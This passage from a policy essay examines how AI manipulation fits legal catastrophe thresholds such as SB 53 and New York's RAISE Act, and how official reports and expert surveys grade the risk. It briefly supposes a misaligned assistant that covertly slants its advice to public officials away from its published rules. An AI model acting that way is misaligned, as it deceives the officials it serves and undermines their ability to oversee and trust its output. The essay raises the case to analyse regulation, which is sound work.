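The best argument for SB 53's approach is that a court can measure deaths and financial damage. Developers know roughly what to look for, and a regulator can't easily reinterpret "50 deaths" to suit a government. An official deciding whether someone's beliefs have been distorted needs a view of what that person would otherwise have believed, which gives the official a lot of power on disputed political questions. A government could accuse a company of manipulation because its chatbot criticised a minister, and the company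 might then make the chatbot less critical of ministers.

In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it probably violated the First Amendment. Romania's annulled election raises a similar worry about the power to decide that voters were manipulated.

Anthropic's proposal suggests ways to limit a regulator's power, such as requiring it to go to court before imposing a penalty and letting it act only on a short list of violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. These limits would be less effective if one of the violations were as vague as "distorting beliefs".

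The free-speech objection is much stronger against a ban on content than against a duty to test a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish their methods, report incidents and keep their promises. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If legislators added manipulation to the risks these laws cover, a developer would have to check whether its model covertly slants briefings, but nobody would lose the right to publish an opinion. A duty to test could still put some indirect pressure on speech. Under the EU Code, a developer can't release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, so it has a reason to make the model less persuasive on lawful subjects too.

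Countable thresholds also depend on judgements about whether a risk was "foreseeable" and "material", and whether a model "materially" contributed to it. These judgements are especially hard when the influence is slow, because many people and events come between the advice and the harm.

The more serious problem is that the thresholds exclude harm spread across many small incidents. If biased safety advice caused 20 extra deaths a year in each of 30 regions, always in small accidents, 1,200 people would die in two years without any single incident killing more than 50. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the thresholds also exclude a loss of self-government that causes no deaths or damage on the required scale.

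Legislators could reduce this gap by counting something other than deaths or beliefs, such as official decisions. A law could require a developer to report when its model's advice to public officials systematically departed from the model's published rules, if more than a set number of official decisions were involved. A regulator could check this by comparing the model's behaviour with those rules, without deciding which policy was right. The law would cover the supplier who secretly orders a slant and the misaligned assistant. It wouldn't cover a shared mistake that is consistent with everyone's published rules, which is probably the hardest version of the problem for any law to address.

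### How official reports grade the evidence

Official assessments can include harms that are hard to count because they don't have to set a legal threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies influence and manipulation as malicious uses of AI, and the loss of human autonomy as a separate, systemic risk. It finds that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments, and that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread.

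That judgement seems right. AI can persuade people in experiments, but most known influence operations have reached few people. Later experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders strengthen the laboratory evidence but don't change the assessment of real-world use. The grade covers how well AI manipulation works and how common it is. It doesn't settle how severe the worst case would be, since even rare manipulation could be catastrophic.

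RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) addresses severity. Congress required the assessment in a 2022 law, which defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm human civilisation on a global scale, with no minimum number of deaths. RAND examined AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. It concluded that AI could amplify several of the other risks and destabilise social, economic and governmental systems, and that it might lead to human disempowerment.

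RAND treats AI both as a risk factor and as a possible source of catastrophe through failing institutions. Its conclusion covers AI's effects on institutions in general, including economic disruption and infrastructure failures, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from influence. Under the 2022 definition, the test case would fail because biased briefings in one country aren't a global harm, which is a different reason than under SB 53. The same bias in most governments might be a global harm, even if it killed nobody.

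### "Concerning" and "catastrophic" in expert surveys

Surveys are often quoted as evidence that experts fear AI manipulation. Most do show widespread concern, but what the answers mean depends on the questions asked.

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and civil society in August and September 2025. They rated the likely severity of more than 30 risks over the next two years and the next ten, on a scale from 1 to 7. Misinformation and disinformation ranked 2nd over two years and 4th over ten. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten.

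Those rankings compare risks with one another and don't give the probability of any of them. A risk could rank second because experts expect a disaster, or because they expect moderate damage almost everywhere. The forum's threshold for a global risk is also much lower than the threshold in most definitions of catastrophe, since the risk only has to affect a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources. Misinformation includes falsehoods that people spread without AI but excludes slanted advice made of true statements.

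AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked questions that help distinguish concern from catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. Not everyone received every question. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, so the 2023 figures may not reflect what researchers think now.

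| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How much concern does AI making it easy to spread false information deserve over the next 30 years? | 86% said substantial or extreme |
| How much concern does AI manipulating large-scale trends in public opinion deserve over the same period? | 79% said substantial or extreme |
| How much concern does AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserve over the same period? | 73% said substantial or extreme |
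| What is the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean about 16% |

More researchers were seriously concerned about manipulation than about engineered viruses, but this doesn't show that they thought manipulation was more likely to cause a catastrophe. A researcher could rate manipulation a "substantial concern" because she expected dishonest elections, while thinking that no society would collapse as a result. Another could think an engineered pandemic very unlikely but far worse if it happened.

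The extinction question, by contrast, specifies a catastrophe but not its cause, so the median answer of 5% covers weapons, misaligned systems, gradual disempowerment and anything else the surveyed researchers had in mind. It also combines extinction and permanent disempowerment in one answer, although influence without an attack is much more relevant to disempowerment.

Neither question therefore estimates the chance that degraded decisions lead to catastrophe without an attack, which is 1% in the earlier model. A survey could ask for that probability directly, with a stated threshold and time period, and could ask separately about misuse, misaligned systems and unintended change. The answers would still be guesses.
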